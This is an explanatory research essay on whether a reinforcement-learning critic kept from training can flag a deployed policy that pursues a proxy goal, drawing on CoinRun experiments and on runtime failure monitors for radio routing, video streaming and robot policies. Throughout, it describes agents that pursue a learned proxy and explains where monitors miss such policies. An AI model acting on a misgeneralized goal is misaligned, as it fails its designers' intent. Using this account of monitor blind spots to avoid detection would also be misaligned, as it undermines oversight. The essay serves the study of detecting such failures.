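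In all three stories, a completely flat critic would output 9 throughout and put the whole −9 on the last step. Other evidence suggests that critics are less flat over longer stretches. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li and colleagues), which used the same base model and training problems, compared the critic's forecasts for correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. Near the start of the text, the correct attempt had the higher forecast little more than half the time. After 4,096 tokens, it had the higher forecast 84% of the time. A critic like this could probably place a loss in the right part of a long episode, but not at the right step.

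### Why the actor and critic may share a mistake

The position-only critic could arise in ordinary training. The actor and critic learn from the same episodes, and if the coin is always beside the wall, those episodes don't favour "coin" over "wall" for either network. Adding a few levels where the coin is elsewhere may not help much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about the policy for rewards scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the best possible average return. Then some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and does badly on the true one. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but not how likely this is.

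A similar calculation applies to the critic. Suppose 1% of training levels have the coin elsewhere, and a policy that runs for the wall earns 4 on average in those levels. A critic that ignores the coin and forecasts 9 in every level adds 0.01 × (9 − 4)², or 0.25, to its mean squared error. Random variation in ordinary episodes already contributes about 9, because a return that is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 9. Learning to distinguish the two kinds of level would therefore reduce the critic's loss by less than 3%.

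Shah and colleagues found that a policy can fail to learn a distinction that is present in its training data. In one of their games, the agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were usually still present, kept preferring shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. In training, it had received reward for apples and never for shields, but policies that always preferred shields still did well enough there.

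The design of the network can add to the overlap. In the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic are small networks on top of one shared image-processing network. If the shared network extracts the position of the wall clearly and the coin only faintly, both the actor and the critic have to rely on that information. They can still make different mistakes, and in the CoinRun experiments they learned different proxies.

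If the critic and the policy share a mistake, the shortfall is still visible at the start of an episode. The critic forecasts reward for reaching the wall, the policy reaches the wall, and the log, which uses the true reward, records 0. But the timing is no longer informative, because the forecast stays high until the end. A log that stops while the agent is waiting at the wall can hide the shortfall itself. If the critic's last forecast of 10 replaces the missing rewards, the calculated shortfall is 9 − 10, or −1.

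### Shortfall and regret

*Regret* compares the policy with the best available policy, whereas the shortfall compares it with the critic's forecast. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret as a "shortfall" of expected return against an optimal policy, so the word needs care. If V* is the best policy's mean return, then

regret = V* − J
average shortfall = V − J

and the two are equal only when the critic's forecast happens to equal the best possible return.

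Suppose the best policy takes every coin that any agent could reach. In the proxy story and the pit story it would earn 10, so the regret is 6. In the sealed-coin story it would earn 10 × 4/9, about 4.4, so the regret is about 0.4. Regret therefore distinguishes the sealed coins from the two faults in the policy, which the shortfall can't do, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Regret also stays at 6 when the critic correctly forecasts the proxy policy's return and the shortfall is zero.

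Regret also cannot distinguish between policies in some levels. If the coin is sealed off, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal and has zero regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, rely on this property to stop a level generator from producing impossible levels, but it is a weakness when inferring goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that if having a goal means matching the best possible performance, every agent counts as pursuing whatever it cannot influence, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is after the cheese.

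Measuring regret is also much harder, because it requires the best policy for each level. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* adds that randomness or missing information can keep regret above zero however well the agent learns. Researchers who choose training levels by regret have therefore used the critic to approximate it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the average size of the critic's errors doesn't generally correspond to regret, and describe two replacements. *Positive value loss* averages how much better the episode turned out than forecast, counting any shortfall as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) subtracts the forecast from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

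An overconfident critic can make both scores higher where regret is lower. In the proxy story, when the agent always runs past the coin in a level, the regret is 10. The agent's best return there is 0, so MaxMC at the start is 0 − 9, or −9, and the positive value loss at the start is 0 if it uses complete returns. In a level where the coin lies in the agent's path, the regret is 0 and both scores are +1. Choosing levels by either score would therefore send the agent back to the levels where its wrong goal doesn't reduce its return.

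Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked these scores on a simulated robot that has to steer to a target using distance readings, its own velocity and the direction of the target. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate and had no correlation with a measure of how much the agent could still learn from a level. Positive value loss correlated weakly with that measure, but with so much scatter that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect the critic's forecasts were poor because the robot saw so little of its surroundings. The result shows how unreliable critic-based estimates of regret can be, but it does not confirm the reversal in the proxy story, because the experiment involved no proxy goal.

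### The case for looking at the shortfall anyway

A shortfall is easy to compute with the saved critic and the true reward. It doesn't require an optimal policy, extra episodes or a guess about which proxy the agent might have learned. It is also a better test than checking whether the average return has dropped. If the deployed agent meets many levels of a difficult kind that it also met in training, its mean return might fall from 9 to 6, and a simple threshold would raise an alarm. A good critic forecasts 6 for those levels, so the shortfall stays near zero.

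Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, make a similar case for using TD errors in a system that routes data packets between moving radios. They compute the errors live from the trained critic and treat a lasting departure from the usual pattern as a sign that conditions have changed. The usual errors don't have to be zero, since only the change matters. They interpret a large error as a sign that the next state, the reward or both differ from training, but the error doesn't identify the cause.

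Engineers who receive such an alarm must choose a remedy, and the right one depends on which story is true. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures which usually improve generalization can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong, because the policy may pursue the wrong goal more competently. More practice on wide pits would fix the agent in the pit story. In the proxy story, it would make the agent run past the coin to the wall more reliably. The shortfall alone doesn't show which remedy is needed, so the engineers also need tests such as moving the coin and the wall separately.

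## Experiments on CoinRun agents that learned a proxy goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues varied the coin and the end wall separately and recorded the critic's output each time. Their tests are still the most direct evidence on how a critic behaves when its policy pursues a proxy goal.

The PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The rewards were the same as in the toy game, and the coin was always against the wall at the right end of the level. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

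Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures. Such rare levels can therefore help more than the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues guarantees.

### Whether the critic responded to the coin

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and compared the critic's average output. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

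A higher forecast near the end isn't suspicious by itself, because a correct critic's forecast would rise there too. The forecast staying high at the end without a coin is more informative, because that scene offers no reward. The agent had not seen such a scene in training, where the wall and the coin always appeared together.

They also made *attribution maps*, which show how strongly the critic's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They relied only on the size of the effect because its sign was hard to interpret. A buzzsaw, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the critic's output. They concede that the coin may still have mattered somewhat. The maps are weaker evidence than the 950 images.

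Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps, then traced the critic's output back to features in a middle layer of the network. One of these features responded to coins and usually raised the critic's forecast, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the agent had learned to value coins.

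jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum version of the CoinRun work, report what happened when the group ran that same published agent on levels with moved coins. Unless it bumped into the coin by accident, it ran past it to the end of the level, just as their own agents did. An apparently correct reading of the critic in training conditions had given no warning of the policy's proxy goal.

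Hilton and colleagues had already described how such a reading can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so training doesn't determine how the critic should divide the credit between them. Suppose the forecast should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three give the same forecasts in training, but they differ once the coin moves:

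| Points added in training | Coin alone in view | Wall alone in view |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 1, wall 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin 3, wall −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin 0, wall 2 | 0 | +2 |

The 950-image test suggests that the critic of Langosco and colleagues was close to the last row.

The forum version has further, less clear evidence. In levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the forecast of the published agent's critic, and no single feature detected coins independently of their surroundings. Jacob Hilton raised two objections in the comments. First, the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from a later version that looks slightly different, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. Second, the group had used the altered levels to select the features as well as to measure their influence, so a weakened coin feature might have dropped out of the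 analysis. Neither objection applies to the 950-image test, which used agents trained on the later version and didn't involve selecting features.

jbkjr and Langosco also plotted the critic's output over one episode with a moved coin. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that the output reacted to the coin. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall. An average over many images could miss a small or occasional reaction to the coin, so "no discernible effect" shouldn't be taken to mean exactly zero.

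Hilton and colleagues also found two small critic-only errors by searching for steps where an action went unusually well or badly compared with the critic's forecast. The coin gives the only reward, so their critic's output is roughly the discounted probability of completing the level. It rose from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. It also fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent resembled a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. Such a spike produces two TD errors that nearly cancel, so a monitor that raised an alarm at any large TD error would react to it, but one that used the episode's total shortfall would not.

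### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so its true rate of stopping there is probably below about 3%. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and fell after the agent passed through it.

They conclude that the actor learned the proxy "move right", while the critic learned "move to the wall". They argue that if the actor had generalized as the critic did, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

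This argument assumes that the policy should head for the states with the highest forecasts, but a PPO policy doesn't use its critic to choose actions. In training, a policy that moved right would soon take the coin, so a forecast that peaked just before the wall was correct. The peak doesn't make the wall a goal of the critic. The two networks could be entirely consistent there, with the policy moving the agent right and the critic predicting that this would soon bring a reward.

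The fall in the critic's output beyond the wall may also be an artefact. Training episodes ended when the agent took the coin, so neither network was trained on images from the far side. Because the game keeps the agent in the middle of the image, the end wall was always to the agent's right in training. Once the agent has passed through, the wall is on its left, where the critic was never trained to respond to it. The output may have fallen only because the wall was no longer in its usual part of the image.

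The actor was extrapolating too, so moving right may have been merely a habit that carried over into unfamiliar scenes rather than a goal. The comparison between goal-directed agents and "devices" was meant to separate these possibilities, but Langosco and colleagues computed it only for a gridworld.

They could reply that such an artefact is what they mean by a different proxy. On this view, a network's proxy is whatever its output depends on when training hasn't determined what that should be. The actor and critic received the same unfamiliar images and, in this design, shared most of their network. The actor still favoured moving right while the critic's output fell. Whatever caused the fall, the two outputs diverged in unfamiliar states, which is where engineers would most want to use a retained critic.

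The reply supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. In new states, the policy's actions and the critic's forecasts can depend on different features of the scene, so the forecasts don't reveal the policy's goal. An engineer who took the peak in the forecast as the policy's target would have concluded that the policy was trying to reach the wall, but its behaviour contradicted this every time. The intervention on the wall distinguished "move right" from "move to the wall", and the engineers only had to watch where the agent went to tell which it was.

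Langosco and colleagues suggest that a mismatch could also arise in the other direction, with a policy pursuing a proxy even though its critic had learned the true value function. Their experiments don't include such a case, since their critic also failed to respond to the coin.

### What a shortfall monitor would probably have shown

Langosco and colleagues didn't compare the critic's forecasts with returns, so this part is an inference from their results. A monitor would have to undo the reward normalization they used in training.

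Suppose the end wall is 35 steps from the start and the critic forecasts a coin there. With γ = 0.999, the forecast at the start is 0.999³⁵ × 10, or about 9.66. Moving the coin wouldn't noticeably change the forecast, since the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's output. If the agent runs past the coin, the return is 0 and the shortfall is 9.66. If it happens to hit the coin after 15 steps, the return is about 9.85 and the shortfall is about −0.2. An agent that missed the coin in half the levels would have an average shortfall of about 4.7.

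The monitor would therefore have raised a justified alarm, but it would not have shown where the agent went wrong. If the agent was stuck at a solid wall, this critic would probably register most of the loss only when time ran out, like the position-only critic in the earlier example. A capable agent whose coin was sealed off there would produce much the same log. If the agent could pass through the wall, much of the loss would appear just after it did.

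If the critic reacted slightly to the coin, as the single plotted episode may suggest, there would also be a small negative TD error when the agent passed it. Averaging the TD error over many episodes, aligned at the moment of passing, might reveal this, but the engineers would first have to suspect that the coin mattered.

### Signals that arrived at the wall

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that would appear before the agent missed the coin. They took a PPO agent that had been trained on ordinary levels and ran it on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the agent requested help, an expert agent trained on moved-coin levels chose the action for that step.

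Their initial signals were five measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next action:

- the probability of the most probable action
- the logit of that action, which is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability
- the probability of the action that the policy actually sampled
- the logit of the sampled action
- the entropy of the action probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly

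The agent requested help when the entropy was above its threshold, or when one of the other measures was below its threshold. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the values they had recorded on ordinary levels.

The agent collected more coins with each of the five measures than without help, and none of the measures was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely requested help when it met the coin. It most often did so at the far right wall, after it had usually made its mistake.

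Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD. It learns to map familiar observations into a tight cluster, then scores new ones by their distance from the centre. They gave it either the raw images or the output of the policy network's penultimate layer. Both versions did better than the action-based measures, though the raw-image version did only barely better.

An agent that requested help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed all five uncertainty measures and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also occur early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. They found no link between the coin's appearance and the requests from the detector that used the policy's features.

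A monitor can improve results by triggering help more often, without detecting the fault, so any proposed monitor, including a critic-based alarm, would need to beat random alarms issued at the same rate. Trinh and colleagues tested action uncertainty and anomaly scores but not the critic's output, so their results don't show how a critic would have performed. The results of Langosco and colleagues suggest that the critic's largest errors would also have come at the wall or later.

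A late alarm is a serious problem for a system that has to prevent mistakes. It matters less for engineers who want to find out afterwards what goal the policy had learned, since they can replay the whole episode. But an alarm at the wall doesn't show that the coin was the relevant object, so they still have to work that out.

The difficulty also arises outside CoinRun. A follow-up study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

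### If the features don't encode the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels to see how well a request for help could be timed. Each helper learned when to use the expert's action instead of the original agent's. This is impractical for most deployments because it requires training in the new conditions, but it shows what information was available.

The helper that received raw images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The helper that received only the original agent's internal features requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Both helpers far outperformed every other method and the expert acting alone.

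Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That is plausible, but the helper might also have had information about the coin and not used it. Requesting help near ledges worked well, so training put little pressure on the helper to extract a faint coin signal. A more direct test would train a small classifier to predict from the features alone whether a coin is in view. The information might also be present earlier in the network and missing from the penultimate layer. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers, although in a different agent.

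If the features really do omit the coin, a critic that uses them would have to give the same forecast for two scenes that differ only in the coin, even if its final layers were retrained. Suppose the coin is in the agent's path in 40% of the new levels and returns are undiscounted. A *refitted critic*, meaning a new critic trained on the deployed policy's own episodes, could learn to forecast 4 on average. It couldn't learn to forecast 10 when the coin is in the path and 0 when it isn't, unless something else in the scene revealed the difference. Its average shortfall would be zero, but its forecasts wouldn't depend on the coin. To test whether the coin matters, the engineers would need to refit the image-processing layers as well, or train a separate network.

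Using separate actor and critic networks from the start might reduce the problem. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared shared and separate networks on the 16 Procgen games, which include CoinRun. For PPO, a separate critic's features carried 41% more information about returns than shared features. They also carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while a separate actor's features carried 20% less. A separate critic might therefore encode a coin that the actor's features omit. But it might also rely more on details of particular training levels, which would make its forecasts less reliable on new ones.

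Using separate networks for the actor and critic doesn't make them independent. The separate actor's features carried 37% more information about returns than shared features, even though no training objective required this. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic influences which states the policy visits during training, because the advantage estimates depend on it. They didn't move rewards away from their usual places, so they didn't test whether separate networks learn different proxies.

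### Critics that do track objects

There seems to be no published rerun of the 950-image or permeable-wall tests, but newer work has addressed parts of the question in other environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered them 276 new pairings of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different goal. Brown and Young inferred this from the agents' choices and didn't examine the critics. A natural extension of the CoinRun tests would be to compare each critic's forecasts for the same objects with the agent's choices.

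A critic can learn to track the objects that matter if training encourages this. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

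They edited saved game states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, keeping everything else fixed, then ran the frozen critic on each version. The forecast was highest when both were present in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if the four forecasts were in random order. In a similar test, the critic gave a higher forecast for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than for an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

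The difference from CoinRun probably comes from the training data more than from the algorithm, since both groups used PPO. Crafter generates a new map for each episode, and the agent encounters diamonds both with and without the pickaxe it needs. A critic that ignored either object would make worse forecasts. In CoinRun, the coin gave the critic almost no information beyond what it could get from the wall. The Crafter tests are also limited, because they check the order of the forecasts but not their size, and they don't involve a policy known to pursue a proxy goal.

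The Crafter critic also seems to have learned a proxy. The agent has no memory, so its critic can't directly count completed achievements. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late game states, and in 89.1% of pairs, both states had a lower forecast with the late inventory. The critic appears to treat a full inventory as a sign that the agent has collected most of the available reward. This shortcut is useful in normal play, but if a deployment started the agent with tools it hadn't earned, most of the achievements would still be available and the forecast would probably be too low. A monitor would then record a negative shortfall, even if the policy were playing as well as before.

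## Monitors that already use critics at run time

Several research groups have run critics beside a working policy to detect when people should stop relying on it. These monitors are the closest existing systems to the proposal, and some raise useful alarms. But their designers tested them with jammed radios, lava pits and unfamiliar connection speeds, not on policies known to pursue a proxy goal.

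### TD errors in a radio network

DeepADMR, which Yahja and colleagues built for a network of moving radios, is closest to the proposal. The radios, or nodes, pass data packets to one another without central control. At each node, a policy trained with PPO decides whether to broadcast a packet to all neighbours or send it to just one. The nodes share neural network weights, but each acts on its own information, mainly estimates of each route's quality and reliability.

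A node can compute TD errors live only if it can observe its reward, so Yahja and colleagues changed the reward. Their earlier routing policy had rewarded all the nodes along a route. The new reward depends on acknowledgements, the short replies that confirm a packet's arrival, because a node can count them itself. A node gains reward if it receives exactly one acknowledgement and loses reward if it receives none or several. It also gets a bonus if it has just delivered a packet to its final destination.

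To establish what is normal, the designers record TD errors while the network runs without faults. In use, DeepADMR measures how far each new error lies from its nearest neighbours in that record. It then looks up p, the proportion of normal errors that are at least as isolated, and updates a running score g:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + log(α/pₜ))

Here α is the level below which an error counts as an outlier, and the alarm sounds when g reaches a set threshold. With α at 0.05 and a natural logarithm, an error with p = 0.01 adds 1.6 to g, and one with p = 0.5 subtracts 2.3. Normal errors soon cancel out a single odd one, so g builds up when odd errors come in a run. A critic with a steady bias can still be useful, since the record of normal errors already contains that bias.

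DeepADMR's score adds up how rare the TD errors are, measured as a distance, whereas the errors themselves add up to the shortfall with its sign reversed. A distance has no sign, so an unexpectedly large reward raises the score just as a missing one does. The alarm therefore shows that something has changed, but not that the policy is earning less than the critic forecast.

Yahja and colleagues trained the policy on 12-node networks without jamming, varying node speed, area size and traffic. In one test, they placed a jammer near the sender and farther from the receiver, so that the sender couldn't pick up acknowledgements. In another, they ran the policy on 50 nodes. The TD errors departed persistently from the normal pattern in both tests, and Yahja and colleagues judge the detector effective. They don't compare it with a simpler monitor, such as a count of missing acknowledgements, so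 it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

Neither test separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill. With the jammer near the sender, a packet could reach the next node but its acknowledgement could be lost, which would lower the recorded reward even if the routing decision was good. For the 50-node test, Yahja and colleagues say that the policy's performance scales properly with network size but that very large networks still produce surprises. An alarm there needn't mean that the policy is failing.

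The local reward also limits which wrong goals the monitor could detect. A policy might learn to send packets wherever acknowledgements come back reliably, whether or not this brings them closer to their destinations. It would still receive most of the forecast reward, missing only the delivery bonus. The designers would need to measure delivery across the whole network to see the full loss.

### Disagreement between critics

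Critics can also serve as monitors when no reward is available at run time, if there are several to compare. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained five PPO agents from different random starting weights on a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle. Agents received a reward of 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for falling into lava or running out of time.

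They then combined the five policies into one agent by averaging their action scores, and ran it for one episode on each of 1,000 new levels. At each step they calculated

U = aμ + bσ

where μ is the mean of the five critics' forecasts, σ is their standard deviation, and a and b are adjustable weights. They tested how well U predicted that the agent would fall into lava within a given number of steps.

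Using the spread of the forecasts, σ, improved predictions of falls most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the fall was one step away. It helped less with a ten-step window or with 25 training levels. With or without σ, falls were easier to predict one step ahead than ten steps ahead.

A one-step warning comes too late to save the agent in CoinRun, because it jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and can't avoid the lava once it is in the air. A drop in the critics' forecast at that point may only reflect a jump that has already gone wrong. To find out whether the agent could still have avoided the lava, engineers would have to restore an earlier state and try other actions.

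These falls were probably failures of skill. Kenton and colleagues drew the test levels from the same generator as the training levels and left the coin on the right, so an agent aiming for the coin and one aiming for the end of the level would have faced the same lava. The spread might or might not have changed if they had moved the coin.

The reaction would depend on how the critics divide credit between the coin and the wall. Suppose an ensemble contains one critic for each of the three divisions described earlier. With the coin and wall both in view, all three add 2 points to the forecast. With the wall alone, they add 1, −1 and 2, and this spread would show that training hadn't settled which object mattered. But if every critic had learned to give all the credit to the wall, they would all add 2 in both scenes, and their agreement would be misleading.

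Some disagreement in this design can also come from differences between the five policies rather than from uncertainty, because each critic predicts the return of the policy it trained with. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) avoided this in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training five value functions for a single policy.

Rotman and colleagues studied Pensieve, a policy that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video. Its reward rises with quality and falls when the video pauses or the quality fluctuates. Pensieve performs well on connections like those it trained on but can do badly on others, so they gave it a fallback, a simple established rule called Buffer-Based.

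At each decision, their monitor discards the two forecasts furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three lie from their own average. It then measures how much this total has varied over the last five decisions, and hands control to Buffer-Based if the variation is too high several times in a row. For comparison, they built one monitor that checked for unfamiliar patterns in the connection speed and another that measured disagreement among five separately trained policies. They tuned the monitors to perform equally well in familiar conditions, so that differences elsewhere would come from the signals and not the thresholds.

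The experiments used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four synthetic sets. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 combinations. On these, Pensieve alone usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. All three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results.

| Monitor | Result on the 30 mismatched combinations |
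|---|---|
| Disagreement among value functions | Highest best-case result |
| Unfamiliar connection speeds | Highest average and highest worst-case result |
| Disagreement among policies | Average below random choice, but a marginally higher median than the others |

Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained policies can choose different actions even when all of them are good. Such disagreement is common even in familiar conditions, so a monitor based on it needs a high threshold and misses real problems. Value functions trained for one policy don't have this drawback. A monitor that uses them can also leave Pensieve in control on an unfamiliar connection if their forecasts agree, whereas the novelty detector switches away from Pensieve anyway. That probably explains why value disagreement had the highest best-case result but was less safe overall.

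The value functions don't need reward at run time, so they are easier to deploy than DeepADMR. But without reward, the monitor can't check whether a forecast came true, so it can't measure a shortfall. It also doesn't need to identify a cause, because it always responds by handing control to the fallback. Only the engineers who later retrain the policy need to know whether it had learned the wrong goal or lacked skill.

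### What the benchmarks test

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a recent benchmark for detecting *out-of-distribution* conditions, meaning conditions unlike those in training. It tests eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. None of the eight uses a value function or TD errors, so the benchmark doesn't show how critic-based detectors compare with the others.

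The omission would be easy to fix. The benchmark's policy is a deep Q-network, which chooses actions by forecasting each one's return, so the published checkpoint can already produce forecasts. The logs include rewards, and other researchers can add detectors without changing the rest of the program.

Mittag and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a faulty moment than to a normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and then measures the prediction error, averaged 0.874. A detector based on patterns over short stretches of time averaged 0.839. One that accumulates deviations, as DeepADMR does, averaged only 0.495, but it wasn't accumulating TD errors, so this result doesn't show how well DeepADMR works.

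In the benchmark, one detector appeared to separate faulty moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.901, but this fell to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared moments at the same time step. The detector's scores had been rising late in the episode even when nothing was wrong. A critic's forecasts also normally rise as a reward approaches, so its errors need to be compared at the same time step too.

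A detector can score faults higher than normal behavior and still raise alarms late if its threshold is too high. The detector with the best AUROC took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data.

The benchmark's nine faults are noisy, missing, scrambled and delayed sensor readings, a sudden shift in the readings, a stuck engine control, and three kinds of altered motion. None of them makes a learned proxy diverge from the intended goal. Moving the landing pad without changing the spacecraft or its sensors would be a test comparable to moving the coin.

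This gap reflects how the field usually defines its problem. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *sensory* anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from *semantic* anomalies, which alter how the environment responds to actions. Typical examples are camera noise and changed gravity, respectively. A moved coin fits neither category well, because the image is accurate and the game's physics are unchanged.

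Even within these categories, detectors can miss unfamiliar forms of fault. Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors couldn't identify noise that was correlated over time, although they had detected independent noise in earlier benchmarks. A detector's good score on one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence that it will detect another kind, and even weaker evidence that it will detect a fault in the policy's goal.

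### Robot monitors that read the policy

Many failure monitors in robotics are built for *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so training produces no critic to keep. Their monitors often use the policy's internal features instead.

SAFE is one of these monitors, and the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a representative example. SAFE attaches a small network to a frozen VLA and learns a failure score from runs labelled as successes or failures. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set using successful runs.

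A score like this is closely related to a critic's forecast. When the reward is undiscounted and either 0 or 1, the ideal critic forecasts the probability of success, as with the mathematics critic described earlier, and a perfectly calibrated failure probability is 1 minus that forecast. But SAFE learns from the finished policy's performance, so its score resembles a refitted critic's more than that of a critic saved from training.

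FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed for robots that learn by imitation, needs no examples of failure. It looks for two signs of trouble:

- unfamiliar observations, which it detects with a network trained to copy the output of a fixed random network on successful runs, and which copies badly on anything new
- uncertain actions, which it detects by sampling many possible movement sequences and estimating their entropy, which stays low if they cluster around a few clear options, even very different ones

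The monitor raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short window, because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes and even successful runs include moments of uncertainty. Römer and colleagues report that it predicts failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

The rule that reduces false alarms would also tend to miss a policy that confidently pursues the wrong goal. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong object shows no uncertainty in its actions. FIPER also looks for unfamiliar observations in the policy's encoding of the scene. If that encoding omits the object that matters, as the CoinRun agent's features may have omitted the coin, moving the object can't raise the novelty score.

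### Monitors that keep learning

A frozen monitor can become less useful as conditions change after deployment. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that updates after every run. It refits only the last layer of its network to the record of successes and failures, while pulling the new weights towards the original ones.

They tested it by replaying 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms, with unannounced switches to another task and another version of the policy. They measured the chance that a failed run received a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task. After a switch, this chance was 0.536 for the frozen monitor and 0.656 for the monitor that kept learning. It was 0.53 for both in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it was 0.71 for the learning monitor and 0.51 for the frozen one.

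Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the monitor that kept learning did worse than the frozen one, averaging 0.56 against 0.62. Jadhav and colleagues also tried training the whole monitor with TD learning, the method used to train most critics. Its hidden layers barely changed, and it never ranked failures clearly better than the frozen monitor.

The value function of the robot policy π*₀.₆ is more similar to the retained critic. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, and its value function also predicts failure. The policy's developers retrain the value function on deployment results between rounds of use.

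Retraining makes a critic better at predicting failure but removes the discrepancy the proposal depends on. Once the critic correctly predicts a misdirected policy's return, that return no longer falls short of the prediction. Developers who want both kinds of information could run the retrained critic for alarms and keep the original unchanged for comparison.

### Attempts to name the cause

Most of these monitors output a single score or an alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor that also tries to explain what went wrong. MIND splits a VLA's internal activity into many separate features and names those that reliably accompany a known fact. Some names describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a decision, such as "gripper about to close".

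MIND's failure score is a weighted sum of named features, so MIND can report how much each feature contributed to an alarm. For example, if a gripper closes short of a bowl while the feature for closing is active and the feature for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged position. A language model then writes the result as a short note.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. In OpenVLA, one of the policies they studied, forcing a motion feature to stay active moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motions. This is stronger evidence about how the policy works than finding that a feature accompanies a motion.

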